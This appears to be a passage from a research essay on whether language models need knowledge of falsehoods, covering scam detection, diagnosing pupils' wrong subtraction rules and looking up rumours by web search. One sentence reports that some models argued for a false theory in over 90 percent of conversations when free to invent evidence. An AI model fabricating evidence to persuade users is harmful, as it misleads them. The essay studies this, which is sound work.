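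A model can learn that script from police warnings and victims' accounts, which report the fraud accurately. Real scam messages would add the wording that criminals currently use, but that wording changes quickly, and a detector that relied on it would again be learning style. For scams, reported falsehoods should therefore provide most of what a model needs, although only a comparison of models trained with and without real scam messages could confirm this.

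### Explaining wrong answers

A tutor needs to know which wrong rule produced a pupil's answer. Suppose a pupil answers 26 to 52 − 38. The pupil may always take the smaller digit from the larger, so 8 − 2 gives 6 and 5 − 3 gives 2. A pupil who borrowed a ten but forgot to reduce the tens column would have written 24. The two pupils need different help, and a tutor can tell them apart with well-chosen problems.

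| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows but doesn't reduce the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| 71 − 25 | 46 | 54 | 56 |
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

The last problem is useless for diagnosis because it needs no borrowing, so a pupil with either wrong rule gets it right. To choose a good problem, a tutor has to work through it with each candidate rule and check that the answers differ. This is a clear example of knowing a falsehood without believing it, since the tutor applies a false rule accurately and then teaches the pupil the correct one.

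A model could learn common misconceptions from teachers' guides, which describe them and label them as mistakes. It might also work out a wrong rule from a pupil's answers without having seen the rule before. This is realistic in arithmetic, where there are few possible mistakes, but harder in history or biology, where a mistake can have many sources. A pupil's misunderstanding of evolution, for example, can come from a film, a family belief or a misread diagram.

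Trainee teachers could also practise on a simulated pupil. The model playing the pupil has to apply the same wrong rule to every problem, which conflicts with the habits that make it a good assistant. The KaBLE results show that models tend to check facts even when a question is about what someone believes. Similarly, GPT-4o, when instructed to stay accurate, sometimes set out to defend a theory and talked itself out of it. Capable models can keep up a false position, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theory in well over 90 percent of conversations when they were free to invent evidence. But a model arguing for a conclusion can use any convenient evidence, while a simulated pupil has to follow its rule exactly. If the rule is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, the pupil has to answer 54 for 71 − 25 and then get 68 − 25 right.

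Training a model on the wrong rule could help it apply the rule consistently, since Slocum and colleagues' models held to a false claim more firmly after training on it than after only reading it in their instructions. But those models were consistent because they believed the claim, and a tutor that believed the wrong rule would be unfit to mark homework, which is also part of its job.

Training one model to play the confused pupil and another to teach would avoid the conflict. A single model might also avoid it if trained on conversations that tell the assistant to pretend. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model this way, the pretence did not carry over into its ordinary answers, but they didn't test whether the model also became better at staying in the role. Some separation of this kind is needed, because Krestnikov's networks, which were given nothing to distinguish a coherent false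 rule from the true one, solved fewer problems than networks trained on random errors.

### Supplying the falsehood when it is needed

A developer could leave falsehoods out of training and let the model read about them when needed, in the user's message or through a web search. In the debunking trials, each participant had already written out a theory and the reasons for it before the model replied. *Just the Facts* shows that one such statement can give the model much of what it needs, since a single message, with no chance to ask further questions, achieved an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect.

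An AI can learn a user's false belief from what the user says, and it can search for evidence against that belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a model with live web access fact-check the 95,707 statements from their first three experiments. Earlier work had found that the model's ratings agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions from a passage on a subject missing from their training, which also suggests that a model can use information it is given even if its training did not cover the subject.

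Searching the web may be all a model needs when someone has stated a claim clearly and the subject is well covered. It is the only option for claims that appeared after the model was trained. Searching becomes risky where reliable pages are scarce, because the results for an obscure rumour may come mainly from the people who started it. It also helps less when a user gives only a fragment of a theory, such as "look into who owned the buildings", and expects the reader to know the rest.

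Looking up falsehoods only as they arise fails when the user doesn't state one. Suppose a user asks which shop near the tax office sells gift cards in large amounts. The question contains no false claim to look up, and a model that had never heard of scammers demanding tax payments in gift cards would give directions. Or suppose a user asks, three days after a vaccination, whether it's safe to keep kitchen foil wrapped around their arm overnight. A model that didn't know the rumour that vaccines contain tracking chips would probably talk about sweating and skin irritation. With that knowledge, it could answer the question and then ask what the foil was for. It should ask rather than assume the user believes the rumour, because they may have read a bad tip about swelling.

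The same difficulty arises whenever a model works unsupervised. A model that summarises a hundred documents won't search for the history of a forged letter unless it notices something suspicious in the letter. Checking every sentence would be slow and expensive, and would still miss a misleading argument made of true sentences.

But recognising a falsehood takes much less knowledge than rebutting it. A model needs only a rough idea of the scam to become suspicious about the gift cards, and it can then look up the details. A few accurate sentences about each common scam, rumour and conspiracy theory could therefore be enough for the model to recognise it and know what to look up. These sentences are reported falsehoods, so curated training data could include thousands of them.

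An index of this kind would work least well for the language that believers use among themselves. Members of a group often refer to their theory by a number, a joke or an innocent-looking phrase, and change it once outsiders learn what it means. A reference work may not record the phrase until months later, if at all. A model trained on the group's posts would be more likely to recognise it. So would a model that could search those posts, if it had a reason to search.
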